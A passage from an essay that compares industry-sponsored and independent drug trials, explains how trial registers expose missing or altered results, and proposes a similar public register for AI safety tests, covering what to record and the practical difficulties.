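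Sponsored studies were 27% more likely than independent ones to report that the product worked and 34% more likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. If 50 of every 100 independent studies found that a product worked, about 64 of every 100 sponsored ones would. There was too little evidence on harms to show whether the two groups differed. The conclusions of sponsored studies also matched their results less often.

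Lundh and colleagues then checked whether the sponsored studies were worse by the usual standards. They found no difference in how studies assigned patients at random, kept track of dropouts or reported their planned outcomes. Sponsored studies had better blinding, which means keeping people unaware of who gets which treatment.

The usual checks cover how researchers ran a study, but they may miss a problem with the question they chose to study. Suppose a company compares its new painkiller with half the normal dose of an old one. It assigns patients at random, keeps everyone from knowing who gets which drug, and reports every outcome. The new drug relieves more pain, and the study passes every check even though the low dose put the old drug at a disadvantage.

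Checks on published studies also can't detect missing ones. Imagine that a company and a university each run 100 sound trials, and 50 in each set favour the product. The university publishes all of its trials. The company publishes its 50 favourable trials and 29 of the others, and holds back the remaining 21. Favourable results then make up 63% of the company's published trials and 50% of the university's. The company's share is about 27% higher, almost exactly the gap that Lundh's team found, even though all of its trials were sound.

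Universities leave disappointing results unpublished too, so this can't be the whole explanation. Some of the gap may have an innocent cause, since companies presumably prefer to pay for trials of drugs that already look promising.

### How registration reveals missing results

A trial register is a public database in which researchers describe a trial before the first patient joins. Each entry gives the trial's purpose, planned size, main outcome and expected finishing date. If the date passes and no results appear, anyone can see that they are missing and ask about them. Readers can also compare the final article with the entry. If a company registered hospital admissions as its main outcome and then published a paper about hours of fever, readers could see the change and ask the company to explain it.

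Roche ran its main oseltamivir trials in the late 1990s, before leading medical journals began in 2005 to require that trials be registered as a condition of publication. With a complete register, the reviewers would have known from the start how many reports to ask for. In the earlier hypothetical example, where a developer submits only the best four of its ten tests, a register would have listed all ten.

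Registration can protect companies as well. Some fear that opponents will search through released data until they find something that looks bad. Doshi and colleagues suggest that people who reanalyse the data should register their plans too, as Hanula and colleagues did.

A register does little if nobody enforces it. Naudet similarly argues in *Medical journal requirements for clinical trial data sharing* that when journals ask researchers to state whether they will share their data, the statements do not ensure that they will.

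### A register of AI safety tests

The entry for an AI test would have to describe the model and the test conditions in more detail than the entry for a drug trial has to describe the pill.

| What to record before the test | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| The exact version of the model, and whether its safeguards are on | The released version may behave differently |
| The tools, computing power and number of attempts allowed | More of any of these can raise the score |
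| What the test measures, how staff will score it, and which result would trigger new safeguards | The developer can't move the threshold after seeing the score |
| Who runs the test, pays for it and owns the questions | OpenAI owned FrontierMath problems used to test its o3 model |
| The start date and the date when results are due | Outsiders can see when a result is missing |

After the test, the developer would add the result, or its reason for stopping early, and any changes it had made to the plan. If the questions were dangerous to publish, it could instead post a digital fingerprint of the file containing them, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. An auditor could later check that the developer had used the questions it registered.

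Medical journals couldn't force drug companies to register trials, but they refused to publish unregistered ones. An assessment body can't force AI developers to register tests either. The *International AI Safety Report* could hardly refuse to cite most company results, but it could mark which tests a developer had registered in advance.

The main difficulty is that AI tests are quick and private. A drug trial takes months and involves hospitals, ethics committees and volunteers, so it is hard to hide. An AI developer can run a test in an afternoon, look at the score and then register the test as if it had not yet been run. To catch this, an auditor would have to compare the register with the company's computing logs.

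Developers also test many unfinished versions of a model during training. If each run had its own entry, the important runs would be hard to find. It would be more practical to register a series of tests once and report every run in it. Some work has no fixed plan, for example when outside experts spend a week trying to get past a model's safeguards. In such cases, the developer could register the number of experts, their hours and their level of access, and later add how many serious problems they found.

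The tests also change, because questions leak into training data or models improve until nearly all of them get full marks. A register would have to allow dated amendments, as drug trials do, and scores from before and after an amendment might not be comparable.

Oseltamivir is still the same molecule that Roche tested in the 1990s, so reports released in 2013 were useful to Hanula's team ten years later. A developer may replace an AI model within months. If outsiders needed four years to get the model's test results, as the Cochrane reviewers did with Roche, they would learn about a product that hardly anyone still used. Developers would have to provide results by the day of release, with a short extension for details that could help an attacker.
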